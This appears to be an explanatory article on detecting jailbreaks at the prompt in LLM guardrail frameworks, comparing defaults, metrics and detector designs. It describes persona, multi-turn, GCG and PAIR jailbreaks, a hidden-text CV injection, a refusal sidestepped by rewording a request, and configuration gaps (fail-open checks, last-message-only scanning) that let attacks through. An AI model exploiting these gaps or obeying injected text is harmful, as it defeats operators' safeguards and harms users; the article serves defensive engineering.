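# Jailbreak detection at the prompt in guardrail frameworks built to validate outputs

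## What guardrail frameworks check and where a jailbreak enters

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Companies that build these models into customer-service chatbots, search tools and coding assistants usually want some control over what goes into the model and what comes out. A guardrail framework is software that provides this control by running checks around the model and acting on the results. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes the model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risk.

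Many guardrail frameworks began as tools for getting well-formed and correct answers out of a model, and their vocabulary still reflects this. Guardrails AI's *Validators*, a documentation page for one open-source framework, describes its checks as quality controls on the outputs of language models. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that a user writes to make the model break its safety rules, and it reaches the application before there is any output to validate. To catch it at that point, a framework must check the prompt itself, and for a long time developers had to add that check as an optional extra or write it themselves.

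The basic unit of a framework is the validator, a single check that takes a text and returns pass or fail. The developer chooses what happens when a text fails. Some validators are a few lines of ordinary code, such as a test for whether a text contains a phone number. Others call a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, an early example from Meta, reads the user's prompt and the main model's response and sorts them into categories that the developer can specify. Its labels are predictions. Dong and colleagues point out that the reliability of such labels depends on how well the guard model has learned the categories, so nobody can guarantee them as they could guarantee the result of a test for a missing bracket.

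### The path of one request

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a financial assistant as an example in its classification of attacks on AI systems. The developer tells the model to be a helpful financial assistant and to keep its answers short. These standing instructions form the system prompt, which the application places before the other text the model reads. A user then asks about a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020.

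The question goes first to the input checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a page on its NeMo Guardrails framework, lists jailbreak detection among them, along with checks for unsafe content, off-topic requests and personal data. An input check can let the text through, block it or alter it, for example by masking an account number. If it blocks the text, the application returns a stock refusal and the model does not need to run.

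If the question passes, the application looks up relevant documents, perhaps a press release with the quarterly results, and a further check may filter them. The application then joins the system prompt, the question and the documents into one text and sends it to the model. If the model can use tools, such as a database query, the framework may also check those calls. The model writes its response, and the output checks examine it for false statements, sensitive data or unsafe content before the user sees it. According to NVIDIA, input and output checks are the most common kinds.

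When several agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) hand work to one another, checks do not automatically run for every agent. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the third agent opens a document, no input check is run on it unless the developer has added one to the tool that fetched it.

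An output check can assess whether the model's response is harmful. An input check has only the prompt, so it must estimate from the wording what the model would do with it or what the user wants. This is harder in some respects, but rejecting a request at this stage avoids any further computation.

### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Three kinds of unwanted input reach such a system, and people often run them together.

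The simplest case is a plainly harmful request. Kumari's *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the newspaper Business Standard, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant how to develop malware. The request contains no trick, so a model with ordinary safety training will usually refuse it, and a check for unsafe content should recognise the subject.

A forbidden request becomes a jailbreak when the user tries again with the same aim but presents it differently. The user may ask the model to play a character exempt from the usual rules, break the task into small steps, or begin with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden one over several exchanges. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that is meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. It gives two broad reasons why manual attempts work. A model's training to follow instructions can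 conflict with its training to refuse, and safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding or a less common language without having learned to refuse it. Attackers can also automate the search for prompts that work, using optimisation methods or a second model that writes and revises the prompts.

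The disguise matters for detection because disguise and harmful purpose can each occur without the other. A novelist who asks a model to speak as a villain uses the form of a jailbreak for a harmless purpose, while the malware request is harmful but undisguised. A detector trained to spot disguises may properly let the malware request through and leave it to another check or to the model. A detector trained to spot dangerous subjects may miss the disguised version of that request.

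Prompt injection is text that diverts a model from the task its application set. David C illustrates it with a recruiting tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The tool instructs a model to score CVs against the job's requirements, but one applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter using the tool did not write that text and may never learn of it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives inside material that the model reads. It works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. A check for harmful content would also be likely to pass the hidden text, since approving a job applicant breaks no safety rule.

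The official definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. NIST also recognises direct prompt injection, where the user's own text overrides the system prompt, and notes that an attacker could inject a jailbreak this way. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the list of risks published by the software-security organisation OWASP, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The programmer and writer Willison (2024) had complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". The difference can matter to a developer choosing a detector, because a product sold as protection against prompt injection may not cover jailbreaks. Below, "jailbreak" means an attack on the model's safety rules and "prompt injection" an attack on the application's task.

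Even when people agree on the terms, they can disagree about whether a particular prompt is a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, over a reported jailbreak. According to accounts collected by Willison, testers gave the model insecure code and asked it to review the code for security issues, which it refused to do. They then asked it to fix the code, and it complied. With further manual work, they turned the results into scripts that tested the patches. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report, considered this ordinary defensive work that bypassed nothing. Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak. Whether the second prompt was a jailbreak depends on which uses the rules were meant to forbid, and the prompt alone doesn't show that. Every published detection rate depends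 on someone having already made this judgment for each prompt.

### When an attack counts as a success

Getting past a detector gains an attacker nothing if the model then refuses. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and comparison of jailbreak guardrails, build this into their definition of success. Let *P* be the prompt, *R* the model's response to it, and *G* the harmful objective that the attacker is pursuing. The function Assess stands for the check, which returns "allow" or "block". The function Judge stands for a separate evaluator, which returns "true" if the response meets the harmful objective. Against an input check, an attack succeeds when

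> Assess(*P*) = allow **and** Judge(*R*, *G*) = true.

Against an output check the first term changes, because the check examines the response:

> Assess(*R*) = allow **and** Judge(*R*, *G*) = true.

In an application that checks both the prompt and the response, an attack succeeds only if both pass and the response is still harmful.

The results of these formulas depend on how the judge is set up. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 5 for how harmful and detailed it was, and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. A more lenient cut-off would have raised the success figures without any change in the detectors or the model.

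### Three rates and a worked example

The pass-through rate is the share of attack attempts that a check lets through. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past every check and draw a harmful response. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a check flags.

In a hypothetical test, an application with one input check receives 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The check blocks 70 attacks and allows 30. The model refuses 24 of those 30 and answers 6 harmfully. The pass-through rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 6%. The check also flags 20 of the harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 2%.

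An attack success rate of 6% looks like the work of a good detector. To find out whether it is, one has to run the same attacks with the check switched off. Say the model, unaided, refuses 90 of the 100:

| | Model alone refuses | Model alone answers harmfully | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocks | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Check allows | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The check lowered the attack success rate from 10% to 6%. It blocked 70 attacks, but 66 of them would have failed anyway. With a model that refused nothing, the same check would leave an attack success rate of 30%. Unlike the pass-through rate, the attack success rate therefore depends on the model as well as the detector.

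Wang and colleagues found an example of this when they placed Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, in front of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful prompts in a Bengali test set, a pass-through rate of 100%. Yet the attack success rate was only 4.4%, or about 14 prompts, the same as with no guardrail. The low rate was therefore due entirely to the model's own refusals, which a reader given only the attack success rate could not have known.

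Comparing the pass-through rates of input and output checks can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues count an attack as passing an output check only if the check misses harmful content in the response. When the model refuses an attack, the response contains no harmful content, so refusals lower the output check's pass-through rate. In their results, the pass-through and attack success rates are identical for each guard model placed after the main model. Refusals don't lower an input check's pass-through rate, so it can look far worse than an output check's even when both protect users equally well.

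False positives matter more in deployment than in testing, because real traffic contains far more harmless prompts per attack. If the detector from the example screened 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, it would catch about 70 attacks and flag about 2,000 harmless prompts, or nearly 29 for each attack caught. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the attacks could achieve. Most detectors score each prompt and flag any that score above a threshold, so a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had deliberately accepted more false positives for Claude Fable 5 by widening what it calls the safety margin, a band of mostly acceptable cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

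The attack success rate is also limited because it averages over whichever attacks the testers collected, and better record-keeping would not fix this. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the attacker searches all possible prompts for the one most likely to draw a harmful response, and can rephrase and try again after each refusal. A detector that stops 99 prompts on a list may therefore still fail against a new wording of one of them.

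Why did frameworks with a place for input checks leave jailbreak detection at the prompt to add-ons and the developer's own code, and how far have they since closed that gap? What must a detector do to tell a jailbreak from a harmless prompt before there is a response? How much of its measured performance remains once an attacker rewords the prompt?

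## What the frameworks' own documentation shows

Dong and colleagues (2024) described an early form of Guardrails AI, which checked a model's answers in three steps. The developer wrote a specification in XML, a markup format, setting out the structure and data types the answer must have. The software turned the specification into a guard, an object that held the checks. The guard then wrapped the model, so that every answer passed through it. If an answer failed, the software wrote a corrective prompt, sent it to the model and checked the new answer.

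Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates a good use of output validation. A model converts a fast-food order into a list in which each item needs a lower-case name and a quantity between 1 and 10. If the model returns a quantity of 20, the guard can correct the number or ask again. The error is a clerical mistake by the model rather than an attack, and the software has rules that define a correct answer.

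Dong and colleagues mention that developers could add classifiers to Guardrails AI to check prompts as well as outputs, for instance for toxic language. These classifiers supported a program that otherwise followed explicit rules, whereas Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails relied on learned components for their main decisions. A jailbreak detector has to be largely learned, so in Guardrails AI it was an optional addition. Dong and colleagues also complain that all three tools supplied basic infrastructure without thorough studies of whether developers could build a satisfactory guardrail from it.

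### Why output validation does not yield a jailbreak detector

A developer can specify in advance what a correct customer order looks like, but no comparable specification exists for an attack. A list of phrases from known jailbreaks would miss new wordings, and a rule against role-play would block a novelist who wants dialogue for a villain. A detector therefore has to estimate from examples whether a new prompt resembles earlier attacks or has the same purpose.

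An output validator also checks the model's answer rather than the user's prompt, which it can't access unless the developer passes it along. Without the prompt, the validator may still catch a harmful answer, but it can't detect that a refusal followed an attempted jailbreak, so it can't warn the developer that someone is probing the system.

Re-asking causes a further problem after a jailbreak, because it leaves the hostile request in place and gives the attack another chance. It works for clerical mistakes because the model is already working toward the output the developer intended, and the error message shows what to fix. Suppose a jailbroken model produces a harmful answer every time, and an output check independently misses each one with a probability of 10%. Without a re-ask, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. One re-ask raises that to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and two raise it to 1 − 0.9³,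 or about 27%. A real model might well return something harmless on the second try, particularly if the corrective prompt identifies the problem, but the extra attempt doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of success.

### Detect Jailbreak and its default action

Guardrails AI now has a validator for detecting jailbreaks, *Detect Jailbreak*. Its documentation lists 24 September 2024 as the date of development and classes the validator as an input check. Developers install it separately from the framework, then run another command to download its models. It scores a text from 0 (safe) to 1 (contains a jailbreak), with a default threshold of 0.9.

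The instructions still use the language of output validation. They introduce the usage example as a check on "a string output generated by an LLM", although both sample strings are plainly prompts, one an innocent question about the solar system and the other a well-known kind of persona jailbreak. The wording probably comes from a template shared with other validators, but it matters because the framework also checks outputs by default. According to Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a guard wrapped around a model checks the response unless the developer adds the setting `on="messages"`, which moves the check to the prompt. A developer who attaches Detect Jailbreak to a model call without that setting would be searching the model's answers for jailbreaks. In a test in the same guide, a user's message fails an input check for personal data, and the resulting error reports a problem "in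 your response".

What happens after a detection is harder to establish. The validator's page gives its default failure action as "noop" (no operation), which means the framework logs the failure and passes the text on unchanged. Unless the developer's code read the result and acted on it, every prompt would reach the model, including attacks the detector had correctly identified.

Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.6.0* says the framework's general default changed in that version, so that a failed validator now raises an exception, an error that interrupts the program unless other code handles it. According to the guide, the old default had left new users unsure whether their validators were working. But the guide to failure actions still gives "noop" as the default, and Detect Jailbreak's page still shows "noop" in the validator's own settings, which might override the framework's. Guardrails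 AI's *Input Validation* differs again, saying that any action other than "fix" on a prompt, which would include "noop", produces a validation error.

These statements can't all describe the same software. Detect Jailbreak requires version 0.5.10 or later of the framework, so its page may date from before the change. A developer can avoid the question by explicitly setting the action to "exception" and using a prompt the detector is known to flag to confirm that the model is never called. For complex applications, Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions over re-asks and automatic fixes because exceptions give the developer more control over what happens next.

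A contributor from outside the company added Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* validator in October 2025. It sends the prompt to a second language model, asks for a score and fails anything above 0.8. It also covers jailbreaks, because its description of an injection attempt includes emotional blackmail meant to draw a harmful response. Its example correctly places the check on the prompt and sets the action to "exception", but the listed default is again "noop", which only logs the result. The default judge is GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that was already in use in 2023.

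Both validators are in a catalogue built mainly for other purposes. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 validators, at least a dozen of them labelled "Formatting". One validator passes a text only if it is exactly two words long. Four deal with jailbreaks, prompt injection or what the catalogue calls trickery. The validator made specifically for jailbreaks dates from September 2024, but Guardrails AI may have had other attack detection earlier, because the catalogue gives no date for one of the four, which uses Rebuff, an existing library for detecting prompt injection.

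Other companies still present the framework mainly as an output tool. Databricks' *Guardrails AI scorers*, last updated in March 2026, introduces Guardrails AI as a framework for validating model outputs. Of the six validators it lists, Detect Jailbreak is the only one that concerns the input.

### A framework that started from the conversation

NVIDIA's framework had a jailbreak check about a year earlier. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, October 2023) describes software that sits between the user and the model and steers the conversation along paths set by the developer. To do this, it first has to work out what the user wants from each message, so a check on the prompt fitted naturally before that step. The researchers called this check the jailbreak rail ("rail" is their word for a check or rule). It asks a language model whether to allow the message. If the answer is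 no, the developer can have the application drop the message and tell the user that it breaks the rules.

There was little evidence that the rail stopped jailbreaks. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on a mixture of harmful and helpful requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With input and output rails together, the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones. But the model blocked 93% of the harmful requests without any rails, so most of them did not need a detector. The researchers advised developers to use the rails to supplement a model's own safety training wherever possible.

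NeMo Guardrails had to interpret the user's message before it could do anything else, while Guardrails AI, as first built, had little need to process the message until the model returned an answer.

NVIDIA's current library includes several ways to check for jailbreaks, but the developer has to switch them on. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes statistical checks, which the developer activates by listing them among the input rails in a configuration file. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* describes an alternative called a self-check, which prompts a language model with the user's message and a yes-or-no question about whether to block it. If the output is yes, the application gives a stock refusal and stops. The developer must supply the question, and NVIDIA warns that its sample questions are only a starting point. The longer sample includes instructions to block any message that contains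 code or a request to impersonate someone, which would make a coding assistant useless and block novelists who ask for a character's voice.

NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* explains that developers can now run Guardrails AI validators inside NeMo Guardrails to check either the prompt or the response. Detect Jailbreak is among the validators NVIDIA has pre-registered, but developers must still install it. NeMo's own rules determine whether to block based on the validation result, so NeMo can block a prompt even if the validator only logs the failure.

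### Defaults elsewhere

The checks in LLM Guard, an open-source library from the security company Protect AI, are called scanners. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* takes one prompt and returns the text, a verdict on whether it is valid and a risk score. The library runs only the scanners that the developer names, as the short program in VIPS's educational page *LLM Guard* illustrates. The developer's code then determines what happens to a flagged prompt. If that code ignores the verdict, the result is much the same as "noop".

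OpenAI Guardrails replaces the software component through which an application normally calls a model. Developers choose the checks in a configuration file. The sample file in OpenAI's *Quickstart* filters web addresses and hateful or violent content in inputs and personal data in outputs, but includes no jailbreak check. If a developer adds one, it raises an exception when it detects a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a check that reads up to ten turns of the conversation by default, so that it can detect a request that builds up gradually. The page of the same name for the JavaScript version states that the check is not meant to catch plainly harmful, undisguised requests. OpenAI assigns those to a separate moderation check, so a developer needs both checks to cover disguised and undisguised requests.

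In OpenAI's documentation, jailbreak detection runs at the same time as the model call. This avoids a noticeable wait, since OpenAI measured a median of about 1.5 seconds for the check with its default model. However, the main model may already have done work on a prompt that the detector then rejects, which for a chatbot wastes some computation. A developer who wants the check to finish first can run it in the library's earlier "preflight" stage.

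Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, for running models from several developers. Its prompt attack filter covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS tells developers to switch the filter on, set its strength from none to high, and choose whether it blocks attacks or only reports them. In June 2025 AWS introduced a stronger version that distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections internally. To use it, customers must opt in to having their requests processed across several data-centre regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

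On Bedrock, a prompt attack filter set to "high" and "block" may still check nothing. One way of calling a model sends the system prompt and the user's text together. Because an attack often looks like a system instruction, the filter needs tags around the user's text, and AWS warns that it does not filter prompt attacks without them. With the newer method, described in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail assesses all the messages in the conversation by default. But if the developer marks one message for checking, the prompt attack filter assesses only the marked content. AWS's example marks only the latest message.

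| Framework | Detector available | On by default | Sees conversation history | Default action on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Yes, by separate installation | No | No, checks each message separately | Documentation conflicts: log only, or raise an exception |
| NeMo Guardrails | Yes, included | No | No for the built-in jailbreak checks | Refuse and stop (self-check) |
| LLM Guard | Yes, included | No | No, takes one prompt | Return a verdict and score |
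| OpenAI Guardrails | Yes, included | No | Yes, up to 10 turns | Raise an exception |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, included | No | Yes with Converse, unless the developer marks parts | Developer chooses to block or report |

All five now offer a detector, but none runs it unless the developer turns it on. This default is defensible because a detector adds delay and cost and will block some harmless prompts, and the makers of a general-purpose library don't know whether it will be used in a public chatbot or a program that sorts invoices. But a buyer who sees "supports jailbreak detection" on a feature list learns very little about any particular application without checking its configuration.

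### What a custom validator has to change

Some developers write their own detector, or wrap one that their framework doesn't support. In Guardrails AI the basic form is short. As Guardrails AI's *Custom Validators* shows, a validator can be a single function, which receives a set of additional data, called metadata, along with the text and attaches an error message to any failure. Filling in that function is not enough, because the surrounding behaviour was designed for faulty answers. The following pseudocode shows what a check for hostile prompts needs instead:

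```
function reply(history, new_message):
    candidate = history + new_message

    try:
        score = jailbreak_score(candidate)
    if the detector fails or returns no usable score:
        record the fault
        return "The service is unavailable. Please try later."

    if score > threshold:
        record the detection
        return "I can't help with that request."

    response = call_model(candidate)
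    if output_check(response) fails:
        return "I can't help with that request."

    save new_message and response to history
    return response
```

The detector runs before the model call, and a detection ends the request. There is no re-ask because the model has not yet produced an answer to correct. Automatic repair is also unsuitable. When applied to a prompt, Guardrails AI's "fix" action edits it and sends the new version to the model. This works for masking an email address, but for a jailbreak it would mean deleting the suspicious phrases without knowing whether the rest was harmless.

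The detector in the pseudocode also receives the whole conversation. A check that reads messages one at a time can miss a request spread over several of them. Guardrails AI has validated message by message since version 0.6.0, and NVIDIA's jailbreak detection functions each take a single prompt. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the web publishing system Drupal, describes checks that received the full chat but examined only its final message. A user could send something that a guardrail should catch, then follow it with a harmless message, and the check would pass.

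In Guardrails AI, a developer could get round this with metadata. The Guardrails AI documentation explains that the developer supplies metadata when calling the guard, so a custom validator could receive the earlier messages that way. This would not work with Detect Jailbreak, which ignores its metadata. A longer input also does not guarantee a better verdict, since a detector trained on single prompts may not classify twenty messages reliably.

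Saving the new message only at the end of the function keeps blocked prompts out of the conversation history. If the application adds each message to the history before checking it, a blocked prompt stays there and goes to the model with the user's next, harmless question. OpenAI's instructions warn against this.

A jailbreak detector may time out, lose its connection or return something that isn't a score. When this happens, OpenAI's library carries on by default and reports that the check found nothing. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, though security engineers would usually say that the system fails open. The documentation gives the example of an invalid model name, which implies that a developer who misspelt the name of the detector's model could run an application for months without the check ever running, while every prompt was passed. A strict setting raises an exception instead.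 NVIDIA avoids part of the problem by validating its jailbreak settings when the application starts, so an impossible threshold causes an immediate error.

By contrast, LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to models from many providers, documents an integration with the PromptGuard detector that, by default, blocks requests when the detector returns an error. The Prompt Injection Detector validator likewise counts an unusable reply from its second model as a failed check, although "noop" would only log the failure.

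The right default depends on the application. If an application blocks requests whenever the detector fails, a detector outage takes down the whole service. Even a 0.5% failure rate on 100,000 requests a day would block 500 requests daily, nearly all of them harmless. Letting requests through avoids this but gives attackers a reason to look for inputs that make the detector fail, and they can keep trying until they find one. That risk is probably acceptable for a recipe assistant, but an agent with access to a company's payment system should block the request.

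### The case for leaving the prompt unchecked

A developer who knows all this can still have good reason not to check prompts for jailbreaks. Harm comes from what the model writes or does, and a check at that point can judge the result however the prompt was worded. It will not block a novelist's request for mentioning a villain, provided the scene the model writes is acceptable.

The argument is strongest when the output format is narrow. If the fast-food tool can return only menu items and quantities from 1 to 10, a successful jailbreak produces at worst an odd order. An input detector would add delay and occasional false alarms for almost no benefit. Here Guardrails AI's original design protects against jailbreaks as a by-product of checking the format, without having to recognise an attack. A single free-text field, such as a note to the kitchen, would weaken that protection, because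 the model could write anything in it.

For a chatbot that answers in ordinary prose, the choice between checking prompts and checking outputs depends on how well each check performs, which has to be measured. Checking the prompt is somewhat cheaper, because a blocked request need not reach the main model. In the guardrails from Pydantic, which publishes tools for building agents, a blocked prompt leads to a graceful refusal, while a blocked output raises an error because the unwanted text already exists and the application has to decide what to do with it.

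An output check can also come too late. Many chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, and Bedrock has a mode that sends text to the user while the guardrail is still assessing it, so a user may read part of a harmful answer before the guardrail blocks it. The problem is more serious with agents, which can send an email or delete a file before writing a final answer. A developer who relies on checks after the model has run therefore also needs to check each action. According to AWS's documentation, a guardrail attached to a Converse call checks the user's messages and the model's text, but not the arguments the model passes to a tool or the results the tool returns, so a developer could easily assume that actions are checked when they are not.

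## How jailbreak detectors reach a verdict

Developers who check prompts for jailbreaks must choose what to measure. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is or how closely it resembles earlier attacks. Others use a language model to classify the user's intent, examine how the prompt affects the protected model, or test whether the request falls within the application's scope. This choice largely determines how much time and computation the check takes and which rewordings will get past it.

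### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities predicted a particular text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

> PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to token *xᵢ* after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave each of four tokens a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. If one of the four had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the perplexity rises to 100. Fluent prose scores low and random characters score high.

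This is useful against one type of automated attack, in which an optimisation program finds a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. The best-known method, GCG, usually produces strings that read as gibberish.

NeMo Guardrails has two perplexity rules, both of which use GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small language model. The length rule divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. The prefix and suffix rule flags the prompt if the perplexity of either its beginning or its end is above 1845.65. NVIDIA applies it only to prompts of more than 20 words.

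Suppose a user sends a persona jailbreak of 3,000 characters in fluent English, with a perplexity of 20. NVIDIA's documentation gives no unit for length, so this example counts characters. The length rule divides 3,000 by 20, gets 150, and flags the prompt. The prefix and suffix rule does not flag it, because both ends are ordinary prose.

Suppose the prompt has 1,300 characters, with 280 tokens of ordinary prose at a perplexity of 20 followed by 20 tokens of gibberish at a perplexity of 5,000. Because the formula averages over all the tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 29. The length rule gives 1,300 / 29, or about 45, and lets the prompt through. The prefix and suffix rule measures the end separately, gets a perplexity of 5,000 and flags the prompt.

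The two rules treat perplexity in opposite ways. NVIDIA introduces both by saying that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity, but under the length rule, higher perplexity makes a prompt less suspicious. The length rule in effect flags long, fluent text. It catches some persona jailbreaks because they tend to be long, but it would also catch a long covering letter that a user pasted in for correction.

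The length rule performs poorly on NVIDIA's data. The default threshold is the mean score of the jailbreaks in that data, and a few very high scores pull the mean well above the median of 47.32, so the rule catches only 31.19% of the jailbreaks. It also flags 7.44% of the other prompts. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks, it would catch about 31 attacks and flag about 7,400 harmless prompts, or nearly 240 for each attack caught. Among the false positives, NVIDIA found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. NVIDIA considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering.

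The prefix and suffix rule scored much better, catching 49 of 50 GCG prompts with a false positive rate of 0.04%. The catch rate was guaranteed, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts. The false positive rate is more informative, because it shows that ordinary English prompts rarely begin or end in gibberish. NVIDIA expects significantly more false positives from both rules on other languages and on computer code.

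An attacker can avoid both rules by writing a short prompt in plain English. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on Vicuna-13B, an open model, in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. The filter cut the success rate of GCG from 80% to 3%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises fluent prompts, stayed at 69%.

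The calculation is much faster on a graphics processor (GPU). With the detector running in a container, NVIDIA measured an average delay of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about 2.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. The code reference, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, lists the ordinary processor as the default. For production, NVIDIA recommends running the rules on a separate server. If the framework can't reach that server, it logs the failure and lets the prompt through, as OpenAI's library does by default.

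### Similarity to known jailbreaks

A detector can also compare a prompt's meaning with that of earlier attacks. An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the simplest version, the developer stores the embeddings of known jailbreaks and known harmless prompts in a database, each labeled as one or the other. The detector embeds each new prompt, finds the closest entries and classifies the prompt by their labels. Vigil, an open-source security tool, uses a database in this way.

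In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) of NVIDIA compared such databases with classifiers trained on the embeddings. Their best detector was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the embedding, and each learns from a random portion of the examples, so the trees make somewhat different mistakes. The final version had 100 trees, each up to 20 levels deep. The researchers assembled 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and used 80% for training.

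NeMo Guardrails offers this detector as an alternative to the perplexity rules. An embedding model from Snowflake turns the prompt into 768 numbers, from which the random forest produces a label and a confidence score. On the researchers' own held-out prompts, it flagged fewer harmless prompts than the best database (0.9% against 3.1%) but missed more jailbreaks (22% against 12%). One likely reason for the lower false positive rate is that a forest can learn which numbers help separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. A database search treats all the numbers alike, including those that reflect the subject, so a harmless question about a villain may lie close to a jailbreak about one.

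Galinkin and Sablotny did not measure the delay, though they expect it to be shorter than a large language model's. Updating the detector also takes little computation, because only the forest has to be retrained on new attacks, while the embedding model stays the same.

The forest is weakest on prompts unlike anything in its training data. It missed 4% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, a collection from the same researchers who supplied most of its training data, but 81% of those in ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with chatbots. Prompts in other languages are also a risk, because NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* (2025), the model card for the released detector, reports validation only on English. The card lists a different mix of training data from the paper but gives the same JailbreakHub scores, so it is unclear which data the released version was trained on.

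Long prompts could also be a problem, because the Snowflake model accepts up to 8,192 tokens but produces a single embedding for all of them. A short hostile instruction in the middle of a long, harmless document may hardly change the embedding's 768 numbers.

### Small trained classifiers

The random forest detector uses an embedding model that was not trained to detect jailbreaks. A trained classifier also starts from a small language model, but training adjusts that model's parameters until it can label prompts directly. The classifier can then recognize particular phrases as well as general meaning, although it may also learn accidental features of its training examples.

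Prompt Guard 2 is the current version of Meta's detector. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version, which let through every Bengali prompt. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both tiny compared with a chatbot. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the classifier labels a prompt malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to work. The earlier version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it found that aim too broad to be useful.

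Much of what the classifier should miss follows from this definition. The plain request for malware contains no attempt to override anything, so it should pass. A disguised version that relies on a believable story rather than an order to ignore the rules should also pass. But a user who tells an assistant to forget the previous instructions and start the letter again arguably meets the definition of an attack.

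Two of Meta's changes are meant to help the classifier handle unfamiliar text. Training now penalises excessive confidence on harmless prompts, which should keep the classifier from memorising them. Meta credits this change with most of the improvement in its private test, where the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 21.2% for the old version. Meta also changed the step that splits text into tokens, so that extra spaces or broken-up words are less likely to hide a familiar phrase. Both changes help with known attack patterns, but Meta warns that attackers may develop new ones to get past the classifier.

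Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at once, and Meta tells developers to split longer prompts into segments and check them in parallel. A 4,096-token prompt makes eight segments. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole prompt would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. Splitting also prevents the classifier from detecting a connection between two innocent-looking passages in different segments.

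The developer has to decide what score is high enough to block a prompt. *Prompt Guard 2*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page on running the classifier of that name as a guardrail, describes a wrapper that selects the more probable of the classifier's two labels, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The wrapper also returns the probability that the prompt is malicious, so a developer can set a different threshold.

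Guardrails AI's Detect Jailbreak builds on the work of a developer known as jackhhao. A data set published under the same name contains 1,306 prompts, 666 of them jailbreaks. A classifier trained on such an evenly divided set will tend to overestimate how common jailbreaks are in real traffic, which may be one reason Detect Jailbreak's default threshold is as high as 0.9.

The validator's code is also linked to a second, even smaller classifier. Catrambone, its developer at Guardrails AI, describes it as a prefilter for some "saturation" attacks and says it is not designed to catch other kinds of jailbreak. The model card doesn't define "saturation", but the term appears to refer to swamping the model with text. The prefilter makes sense as a quick first check, but it would provide very little protection on its own.

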